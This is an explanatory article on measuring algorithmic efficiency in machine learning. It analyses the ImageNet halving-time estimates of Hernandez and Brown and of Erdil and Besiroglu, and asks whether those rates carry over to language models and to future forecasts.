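# Do algorithmic efficiency trends measured in image classification extend to other areas of AI and to the future?

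## What algorithmic efficiency is and how its rate of improvement is measured

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning measures how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method trains a system to the same accuracy as an old one with half the arithmetic, its algorithmic efficiency is twice as high. Algorithmic progress is the rise of that efficiency over time. The best-known measurement comes from image classification, the task of naming the object in a photograph, where the computation needed to reach one fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Forecasters have since applied similar rates to language models, to AI as a whole and to future decades. Whether this is justified depends a good deal on what exactly the rate measures.

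### Training, FLOP and ImageNet

A modern image classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the OpenAI paper behind the 44-fold figure, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculate the total by multiplying the FLOP for one training image, the number of images in one full pass through the data (an epoch) and the number of epochs a network takes to reach the target accuracy. A method can therefore reduce the total by using fewer FLOP per image or by needing fewer epochs, even if the other number rises somewhat.

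Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that training AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. For language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate total training compute as roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

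The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that online workers sorted by hand. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used a subset of them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version fixed in 2012, which has 1,000 categories (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines the two usual scores. Top-1 error is the share of images that the network labels wrongly, and top-5 error is the share for which the right label is not among its five best guesses. Accuracy is 100% minus the error.

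*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet) and 2.25% in 2017, against about 5% for a trained human. The contest dropped its classification track after 2017. These figures don't show how much computation each network used, and a network that lowers the error by a point may have used far more than its predecessor. Raising accuracy by a point is also much harder at 95% than at 80%.

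### Cheaper chips and better methods

Training gets cheaper for two separate reasons. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and methods improve, so a given result takes fewer FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls FLOP per dollar hardware price-performance and performance per FLOP algorithmic efficiency. The two gains multiply, so if each improves tenfold, the same result costs a hundredth as much.

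Measuring in FLOP, unlike measuring in dollars, excludes the effect of the chips used. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DawnBench, a public competition in which the cost of training a classifier to 92.9% top-5 accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. That drop combines the effects of better methods, faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of existing chips.

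The standard measure of hardware progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its summary of the Hernandez and Brown result, OpenAI notes that a chip held 64 transistors in 1965 and that an iPhone 11, released in 2019, holds 8.5 billion. That is about 27 doublings in 54 years, or one every two years. Comparisons with algorithms usually treat the law as a steady two-year doubling of FLOP per dollar, which is a factor of 11 over seven years. Actual growth in FLOP per dollar had already slowed by 2020, so a claim that an algorithm "beats Moore's law" compares it with an idealised version of the law.

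### Halving times

A halving time is the time in which the computation needed for a fixed performance falls by half. It is the same number as the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, and studies use either name. If the computation falls by a factor F over T months, the halving time h is

h = T / log₂(F)

and a halving time of h months gives a yearly factor of

2^(12/h)

The 44-fold fall in training compute over seven years amounts to about 5.46 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 44), or one every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu used another method on the same benchmark and found a halving time of nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found about eight months for language models.

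| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly fall in computation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.41× | 29% | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 41% | 181× |
| 9 months | 2.52× | 60% | about 10,300× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 65% | about 32,800× |

Sixteen months and nine months sound like neighbours. After ten years of compounding they are a factor of 57 apart.

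The same rate of improvement can be expressed in different units, which causes some confusion. An efficiency gain of 68% a year is the same as a 41% yearly fall in computation, since 1/1.68 is about 0.59. Forecasters often prefer orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and a nine-month halving time is 0.4 in those units. The "3× a year" that people quote for language models corresponds to an eight-month halving time, rounded up from about 2.8×.

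### Scaling laws, and gains counted in computation

Better methods are only one way to improve a model. The other is to spend more computation, and anyone who wants to credit the method has to know how much the spending would have done by itself. A scaling law supplies that. It is an empirical formula linking a model's error to its size, its data or its computation, and in its simplest form it is

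L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training computation and L is the loss, the error that training reduces (for a language model, roughly how badly it predicts the next token). L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law in this form and warns that it is a local empirical model, since the exponent can change from one regime to another.

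Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models followed a power law in computation, with no floor, across eight orders of magnitude. The exponent α was about 0.05, so doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

Algorithmic gains sound so large in FLOP because a small reduction in loss can require a large increase in computation. If loss falls as a power of computation, with the same exponent α for both methods and no floor, switching to the new method is equivalent to multiplying computation by (old loss / new loss)^(1/α). Suppose the new method lowers loss by 5% for the same computation. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in computation if α is 0.05, but only a 1.7-fold increase if α is 0.10, even though the model improves by the same amount in both cases.

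The factor is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it by comparing two models trained with the same amount of computation, C, one with the innovation and one without. Researchers measure the performance of both, then estimate C′, the computation that a model without the innovation would need to match the better score. The gain is C′ divided by C, so if the model without the innovation needs five times the computation to catch up, the gain is 5.

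Davidson and colleagues built the measure for techniques added after the main training run, and their examples show that the size of a gain depends heavily on the test. Toolformer, a small language model taught to use a calculator, a calendar and similar tools, outscored GPT-3 on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. On question answering, Toolformer outscored a model trained with only about seven times as much computation as Toolformer, so the twentyfold figure does not apply to tool use in general.

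Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, widen the definition by letting the gain depend on training compute, C. The same innovation may give a twofold gain in a small training run and a twentyfold gain in a large one. They also define every gain relative to a reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline.

Effective compute applies the idea to a whole field over time by multiplying actual computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. OpenAI compares it to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP in 2019 accomplished more than a FLOP in 2012. Hernandez and Brown imagine researchers scaling up 2012 models until they match those of 2018, with more computation, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". By their estimate, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold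 in actual computation over those years while efficiency rose 25-fold, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold. They call this part of their paper speculative. It is speculative because it multiplies an efficiency gain measured on a mid-sized image classifier by the growth in computation for the largest experiments of any kind.

### Fixing a threshold or fitting a curve

Researchers have two main ways of estimating the rate of improvement from historical data. The fixed-threshold method finds the least computation used each year to reach a chosen level of performance, then uses the trend to calculate how long that amount takes to halve. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's level, which was 79.1% top-5 accuracy in their own re-run, slightly below the original contest entry. A major advantage of this method is that every data point is an actual training run, so the result doesn't depend on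 an assumed formula.

This measure's weakness is that it depends on the choice of threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that old models soon reach an easy threshold through growth in computation alone, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. They also note that an old model may need arbitrarily large amounts of computation to reach a hard threshold. Under the scaling law, if the threshold is below the old method's floor, the old method never reaches it and the measured gain is infinite.

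Comparing models released close together can also distort estimates of yearly efficiency gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against comparing xAI's Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out roughly a month later with similar scores and, by outside estimates, a fifth of the training computation. Compounding that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million.

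The statistical method uses many published models at once, including those that set no record. It takes a scaling law, adds a term for the calendar and fits the whole thing to the data. Reduced to one input, and leaving out the floor, the formula is

L = A × C^(−α) × e^(−γ(Y − Y₀))

where Y is a model's year of publication, Y₀ is the reference year and γ is the speed at which the loss falls with time when computation stays the same. Setting L constant and solving for C gives a halving time, in years, of (α/γ) × ln 2. Put less formally, if waiting a year lowers the loss by as much as doubling the computation would, the halving time is a year.

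Ho and colleagues fit separate efficiency terms for parameters and training text. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the two rates of improvement add. If the parameters and text needed to reach a given loss each halve every 16 months, the computation needed halves every eight months.

A fit of this kind does not depend on a single threshold, but it assumes that the gain grows at a constant exponential rate and depends only on the date, which implies that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given day. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, the research group where most of Ho's co-authors worked, acknowledges that the assumption of equal laboratories is false.

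The same essay raises the question of whether gains from better training data count as algorithmic efficiency, since better data also lets a model reach a given score with less computation. OpenAI's rules for ImageNet efficiency records exclude such gains by allowing no other training images. Most language-model studies have no such restriction, and Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain in language comes from better data. A vision rate measured on fixed data is therefore not quite comparable to a language rate that includes improvements in data, even when the numbers agree.

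### Catching up and pushing ahead

Fixed-threshold measurements begin only once someone has reached the threshold, so they record catch-up progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best performance anyone can get from a given computing budget. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, explains why only catch-up progress is practical to measure directly. Measuring how far algorithms had moved the frontier since 2012 would have required training a 2012 model at an enormous scale, which nobody did. The usual substitute is to train a family of small old-style models, fit a scaling law and extrapolate.

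Catching up to an existing capability is faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI observes that distillation is hard to fit into the concept of effective compute, since it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities without improving what the largest compute budget can achieve.

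On the other hand, Hernandez and Brown think that the largest efficiency gain often comes when a capability is first reached. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken at least a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo used. A catch-up measurement starting from AlphaGo would miss that gain, just as the 44-fold figure excludes AlexNet's own gains over its predecessors. A catch-up rate can therefore overstate or understate progress at the frontier, which is what matters for forecasting new capabilities. But it is the right quantity for estimating how soon a small group could copy last year's best model.

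### Two inferences

Using the 2012–2019 vision rate to predict how much compute it will take to train a language model in 2035 assumes both that a rate measured in one domain holds in another (transfer) and that a past rate will hold in the future (extrapolation). OpenAI lists these as separate limitations of its result, saying it is unclear how far the trend generalises to other tasks and declining to speculate about whether it will last.

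The efficiency trend in image classification could extend to other areas of AI without continuing into the future. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the vision gains to techniques that are not specific to images, such as better ways of connecting a network's layers and of keeping its internal numbers in a workable range. These techniques could have improved efficiency at the same rate in vision and language, and progress could then slow in both once the best ideas were in use or research budgets stopped growing.

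A trend can just as well continue over time without extending to other areas. OpenAI compares DNA sequencing, where price efficiency doubles every ten months, with solar energy, where it doubles every six years, and transistor density, which doubles every two. Each trend could continue steadily for another decade, and the solar rate would still not help predict the price of sequencing a genome.

Measurements in several domains over the same years can test whether a trend in image classification extends to other areas of AI, but only a long series within one domain, or an explanation of what drives the gains, gives much support for extending the trend into the future. Even a perfect match between vision and language up to 2023 would be little evidence about the rate in 2035. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision,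 which was estimated from data on ImageNet models. It has a separate parameter for each inference, with a multiplier for the move to another domain and a ceiling on how far efficiency can still rise. The default values for both came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

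## The ImageNet measurements: a halving every 16 months, then every nine

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by training ready-made versions of well-known image classifiers on ImageNet from scratch. Most came from the example code for PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks). For each network, they counted the computation used through the epoch in which it first matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own retrained AlexNet. They barely changed the recommended settings, so the results are closer to the computation a competent user of the standard code would have needed than to the minimum an expert could have achieved.

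### The 44-fold calculation

The full calculation multiplies the product of epochs, images and FLOP per image by 3, because training handles every picture twice. In the forward pass the computer runs the picture through the network to get a label, and in the backward pass it works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. For the oldest and newest networks in the study, the arithmetic is:

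AlexNet (2012): 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3 = 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0 (2019): 4 × 1.28 million × 0.39 billion × 3 = 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP

Dividing the first by the second gives 44. The number of images and the factor of 3 cancel, so the result depends only on the number of epochs (90 against 4) and the operations per image (0.77 billion against 0.39 billion).

The paper's appendix has a mislabelled column, which lists the two totals as 266.1 and 6.0 teraflop/s-days. A teraflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^12 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, so the label overstates AlexNet's computation nearly a hundredfold. The numbers fit if the unit is 10^15 FLOP. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of efficiency records that the company started alongside the paper, has the correct values of 3.1 and 0.069 teraflop/s-days.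 The ratio between the totals is 44 in both sources.

The 2.7 × 10^17 figure also differs from the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP that Erdil and Besiroglu give for AlexNet, probably because of a counting convention. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and some tools count that pair as one operation. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier OpenAI analysis of training computation, counts it as two. Doubling 2.7 × 10^17 gives about 5.3 × 10^17, which is close to the later figure. The convention doesn't affect gains measured within one study, because it cancels out, but comparing figures across studies can produce a spurious twofold gain.

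### Fewer epochs or cheaper epochs

Six of the 16 networks compared set a record for the least computation when they were released. Hernandez and Brown split each record's gain into the part from needing fewer epochs and the part from using less computation per epoch. The dates below come from OpenAI's list.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
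|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Some gains came from training for fewer epochs and others from using less compute per epoch. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but made up for it by learning in 8 epochs. ShuffleNet needed more than twice as many epochs as MobileNet, but each epoch took a quarter of the compute.

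Ten networks set no record, including two that were built for higher accuracy and were too big to reach AlexNet's accuracy efficiently. VGG-11, released in 2014, was more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained but needed 38% more computation to match AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 was newer and more accurate than GoogLeNet but used about twice as much computation to reach the same target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, its efficiency at that target rose 2.1-fold. The method therefore partly measures how well a network's size suits the accuracy threshold.

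The published halving time of 16 months is also slightly longer than the 15.4 months calculated from the first and last records alone. The 16 probably comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six records, which gives a halving every 15.8 months.

### How far the 44-fold figure could move

Six records are a small sample, and a few decisions about how to train the networks change the result noticeably. Hernandez and Brown disclose most of these decisions.

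The AlexNet baseline reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained another 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If the original designers had stopped at epoch 62, the calculated gain would have been 30-fold, which over the same seven years is a halving every 17 months rather than 16. Halving times depend on the logarithm of the total gain, so errors in the gain change them relatively little. If the true gain were half or double the published one, the halving time would be about 19 or 13 months.

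The learning rate, which is the size of the step by which training adjusts the parameters, matters more. The usual recipe in those years cut it tenfold every 30 epochs, and many of the networks trained that way reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, whatever their design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. The change often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. GoogLeNet reached the target in 8 epochs under the smooth schedule. If it had needed 31, its 4.3-fold gain over AlexNet would have been about 1.1-fold.

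EfficientNet, the last network in the series, was not among the networks they trained. Mingxing Tan, one of its designers, supplied the figures and ran it with one warm-up epoch (a short opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from near zero) instead of the standard five. The network reached the target in four epochs, so a five-epoch warm-up would not have finished by then. The 44-fold figure counts only the final training run and leaves out the computation used by the automated search through many candidate designs that produced EfficientNet. Excluding EfficientNet changes the halving time little, because ShuffleNet v2 had reached a 25-fold gain by June 2018, which also works out at just under 16 months per halving.

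Other choices push the estimate down. The later networks' settings were tuned for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so more tuning could only have made them look better. The retrained AlexNet probably benefited from better starting values for its parameters than the 2012 original had. The count also leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic. Overall, Hernandez and Brown think 44 is too low.

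Hernandez and Brown made one check on their choice of threshold, using the much harder target of ResNet-50's final accuracy, 92.9% top-5. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached it in 71 epochs with a tenth of the computation. They report a tenfold gain in four years and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised by how close that was to 16. But a tenfold gain is 3.3 halvings, which over four years is one every 14.5 months. OpenAI's public list gives 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days for the two networks, a ratio of 23 rather than 10, which would mean a halving about every 11 months. The check supports a broadly similar rate at a harder target but doesn't establish the rate to within a month.

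The same paper also gives rough estimates of the computation needed to run a trained network. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet needed an eighteenth as much computation per image, a halving every 15 months. Three and a half years after ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 needed a tenth as much, a halving every 13 months.

### A formula fitted to 124 published networks

Erdil and Besiroglu collected data on 124 image classifiers from the research literature and trained none themselves. They recorded each classifier's top-1 accuracy, number of training images and training computation, and fitted one formula to all of them at once. They took at most three networks from any one paper. They left out re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and networks from automated design searches, because these probably scale differently. These rules exclude the kind of data behind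 the 44-fold figure, as well as its final data point.

Few papers report training computation, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. When possible, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and epochs. Otherwise, they multiplied training time by the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate, which they often assumed to be 30%. OpenAI used essentially the same methods and aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

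Their formula says that accuracy P is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for computation and one for data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

Computation and images are measured in multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula then gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61% accuracy, compared with an actual figure of about 63%. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, either input can limit accuracy. With unlimited computation, σ(C) approaches 1, but the formula still caps a 2012 method trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images at 85.6% accuracy.

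The halving time is again the wait that does as much good as a doubling of the computation. Waiting a year raises C by 0.159, and a doubling raises it by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, so:

halving time = ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

The published figure is 8.95 months because Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the results of 100 refits, and the refits with long halving times raise the average. Each refit used a random resample of the 124 networks, a procedure called bootstrapping. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

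Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates imply that better algorithms multiply the effective computing budget by about 2.7 each year, which agrees with a halving time of eight or nine months. The paper gives the growth as 100.96% a year, which could be misread as a doubling every 12 months. The figure is the ratio of the year coefficient to the computation coefficient, 1.0096. Because computation enters the formula as a logarithm, this ratio is a growth rate in logarithmic units, and the yearly factor is e^1.0096.

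The interval runs from a 1.4-fold to a 10-fold yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given accuracy. Over ten years, those rates would compound to gains of about 26-fold and 15 billion-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that the data are too few and too poor to identify the formula cleanly. Several quite different sets of coefficients fit about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resamples one of the alternatives fits best. They also had to add a mild assumption that all the coefficients are small, because without it about 5% of resamples produced unrealistic values for the effect of data.

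The effect of data is the least certain part of the fit. The year coefficient in D, 0.019, is smaller than its standard error, so the fit shows no clear improvement over time in how well methods use training images. In the discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the LessWrong forum post announcing the study, one of the study's two authors explains that more than half of the networks share the same training set. That leaves little variation from which to estimate the effect of more images.

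Erdil and Besiroglu also used the formula to divide the rise in accuracy among algorithms, computation and data. The shares depend on the order in which one replaces the old values with the new, so they averaged over every possible order, a method called the Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and computation for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much later and larger network, the split is 42% algorithms, 44% computation and 15% data. They conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years. The smaller share for ViT-e can only reflect faster growth in computation and data, not slower algorithmic progress, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year.

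### How much the threshold matters

To back up their objection that the 16-month figure depends on the chosen threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They sum this up as a variation of about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's summary of the paper and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a short essay on these measurement problems, both repeat the phrase. But nearly all of the variation is in the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third.

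The last row gives a halving time of 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88% accuracy. Nobody observed that rate, and it appears to come from the fitted formula. Putting the year 2017 and ImageNet's 1.28 million images into the fitted equations gives halving times of 7.7, 7.4, 6.7 and 5.4 months for the first four rows. These match the published table almost exactly, so the table appears to describe the formula and not a separate measurement of the least computation needed at each accuracy level. For 2017, the formula also caps accuracy at 86.7% for a network trained on ImageNet alone. The cap rises slowly with time, and just after it passes 88%, the computation needed for 88% goes from infinite to finite but enormous, then keeps falling very fast. The equations give a halving time of 0.67 months when the cap is close to 88%.

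The argument that harder thresholds should show faster progress still holds. The ResNet-50 check in Hernandez and Brown also supports it once the arithmetic is corrected, with a halving time of 14.5 months at ResNet-50's accuracy against 15.4 at AlexNet's. But for accuracy levels that many networks have comfortably passed, the evidence suggests a modest effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, but their own table is evidence against this. At 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, the halving time is 7.7 months, less than half the 16 months in the other study. If the threshold were the cause, the two studies should agree at that level.

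Their second reason is that libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips have improved a great deal. Retraining a 2012 network with modern libraries gives it the benefit of those improvements, which shrinks the apparent gap between old and new networks. This would be a strong argument if the study had measured time or money, but Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library carries out the same operations in less time. Better software could affect the count only through changes to the training itself, such as the improved starting values in the retrained AlexNet.

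Part of the gap probably comes from converting accuracy into computation, which the fitted formula requires because its networks differ in accuracy. Hernandez and Brown avoid this step because all their networks are trained to the same accuracy. The formula treats any improvement that computation and data do not explain as progress over time, then divides it by the computation coefficient to convert it into FLOP. The confidence interval for that coefficient runs from 0.075 to 0.229. With the yearly improvement held at 0.159, those two values would give halving times of about 4 and 12 months.

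Random errors of a factor of two or so in the estimates of training computation could make the coefficient too small, because they would make the link between computation and accuracy look weaker than it is. Since later networks also tend to be bigger, the regression would then attribute some of the effect of computation to the passage of time, making the estimated halving time too short.

Researchers' choices can also bias the coefficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much to spend on a training run after seeing how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the biggest models, a fit like this one attributes some of the methods' effect to computation and understates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with good methods instead do smaller training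 runs, because they are already ahead and have no need to spend more, the fit overstates it.

Whitfill simulated the effect with the dates and dataset sizes of the language models that Ho and colleagues studied. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ from one another. The direction of the bias in vision is unclear, because networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet combined clever designs with tiny computing budgets, while other groups had both the newest methods and the most chips.

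Retraining avoids this particular problem, because Hernandez and Brown trained the networks with nearly the same recipe and measured the computation directly. However, their result is based on six networks, while the fitted formula is based on 124.

It is also possible that the two estimates don't really disagree. Epoch AI notes that 16 months lies inside the later study's interval of 4 to 25 months. But Epoch AI's forecasting tool gives a narrower 80% interval for the same estimate, 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or halving times of about 15 down to 5 months, and 16 months falls just outside it. The vision data favour a halving time shorter than 16 months without ruling 16 months out, and a forecaster who treats nine months as an established fact is assuming much more precision than the study has.

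### What neither study can show

Hernandez and Brown measured only catch-up progress, which is how much less computation new methods need to reach an old level of performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes this from how much more computation old methods would need to match new performance. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, time and computation add up inside C, so a year's progress in that term is equivalent to the same multiple of computation for a small network as for a huge one. This assumption makes the two quantities nearly equal, differing only by the small improvement in D. According to the essay, they may differ more in reality, especially over a decade, but there is little experimental evidence on whether they do.

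A related assumption is that better methods and more computation can substitute for each other without limit. In the LessWrong discussion, the study's author says that this assumption did not come from the data. Researchers tend to train networks of about the usual size for the year, so the data include few of the cases that would test it, such as an old method with a great deal of computation or a new method with very little. The author advises against using the formula for such combinations. The author also calls ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" for judging vision systems, but used it because nobody had results for older networks on the better ones. Around 1% to 2% of ImageNet's images also have wrong labels, whereas the formula allows accuracy to reach 100%.

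Neither study can establish whether the rate was constant, and the record networks give only a rough indication. Computation halved about every 13 months from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, every 23 months from GoogLeNet to MobileNet, and every 13 months from MobileNet to EfficientNet. This could be a slowdown followed by a recovery, or it could be chance, since the middle period had no new record for two and a half years and then two within three months.

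Erdil and Besiroglu's formula uses a single rate of progress. They would have preferred to estimate a rate for each year, but their dataset has too few networks, and those are concentrated in the later years. They warn against reading their result as evidence that the pace "has actually been constant".

More data would help, and OpenAI set up its public list partly to collect them, inviting anyone to submit methods that reach the same accuracy with less compute. The company last changed the list on 1 June 2020, and the most recent vision entry is EfficientNet, from May 2019.

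## Three positions on whether the vision rate carries over

The ImageNet studies measured one task, so it is unclear whether their rate applies to language models or to AI in general. Some researchers think it roughly does, at least in well-funded fields with visible progress. Others think it is too high for other areas, because people tend to measure trends where progress has been good. The newest view is that no field has a single rate, because the measured rate depends on the size of the training runs and on which old method serves as the baseline.

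### The case that it roughly carries over

Hernandez and Brown limit their claim to certain kinds of task and do not say that computation halves every 16 months across AI. The tasks they measured had all received large amounts of researcher time or computation, and people in the field generally agreed that capabilities had improved a great deal. Hernandez and Brown suspect that other tasks like these would show similar rates and, less confidently, that image recognition, natural language and games would do so as whole domains. They make no prediction for tasks that don't meet these conditions, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

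Hernandez and Brown think the vision rate could carry over mainly because they consider the techniques behind most of the 44-fold gain "relatively task-agnostic", so other fields should be able to benefit from them too. The similar rate of improvement at ResNet-50's accuracy also reassured them.

Hernandez and Brown then look beyond neural networks. Training a network is an optimisation problem, a search for the parameter values that give the least error. Choosing a chess move and planning a schedule are also optimisation problems, and researchers had already found decades of steady algorithmic gains in several problems of this kind. Hernandez and Brown suggest that there may be an algorithmic Moore's law for "optimization problems of interest", and that the ImageNet trend may be one stretch of it. Such a law would cover whichever problems people care about at the time, so gains would have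 to compound as a field moved from one benchmark to the next. They point out that this would be harder to measure than progress on a single problem.

The analogy with older fields makes exponential progress in AI less surprising, but it gives little reason to expect a doubling time of 16 months. Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware in those fields. If hardware performance doubles every two years, algorithms would double performance every two to four years.

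Ho and colleagues test more directly whether the vision rate carries over, by applying much the same statistical method to language models. Their estimated halving time, about eight months, falls inside the uncertainty intervals for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and some families of classical algorithms. They conclude that progress in language is "comparable to, and perhaps on the faster end of" the rates earlier studies found in other fields.

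This test is easy to pass because the vision interval runs from about 4 to 25 months, so a language estimate of five months or two years would also have counted as comparable. Erdil and Besiroglu, who produced the vision estimate, also co-wrote the language study, and a bias in the method the studies share could skew both estimates in the same direction. Ho and colleagues call language modelling an "unusually rapidly-advancing field" and group it with vision and reinforcement learning, while noting that other areas of computing have stagnated. Their result therefore supports transfer between popular areas of machine learning, but it is much weaker evidence about unpopular ones.

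### Averaging vision with language

More recently, Tadepalli (2026) used the vision rate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this happens only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at those tasks both grow fast enough. Efficiency means useful output per unit of computation when running a trained model, and it must grow faster than research effort. The model therefore needs a single number for efficiency growth.

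No study measures exactly that number. The closest estimate comes from the falling price of running open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of better hardware, the price falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. But this estimate covers few models over a short period. Tadepalli therefore averages it with three estimates from training, each of which covers about a decade, counts FLOP directly instead of inferring them from prices, and holds performance fixed.

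The table gives the rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so that 0.69 is a doubling every year.

| Estimate | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost at a fixed science score | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Language-model training | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Language-model training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
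| ImageNet training | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5× | |

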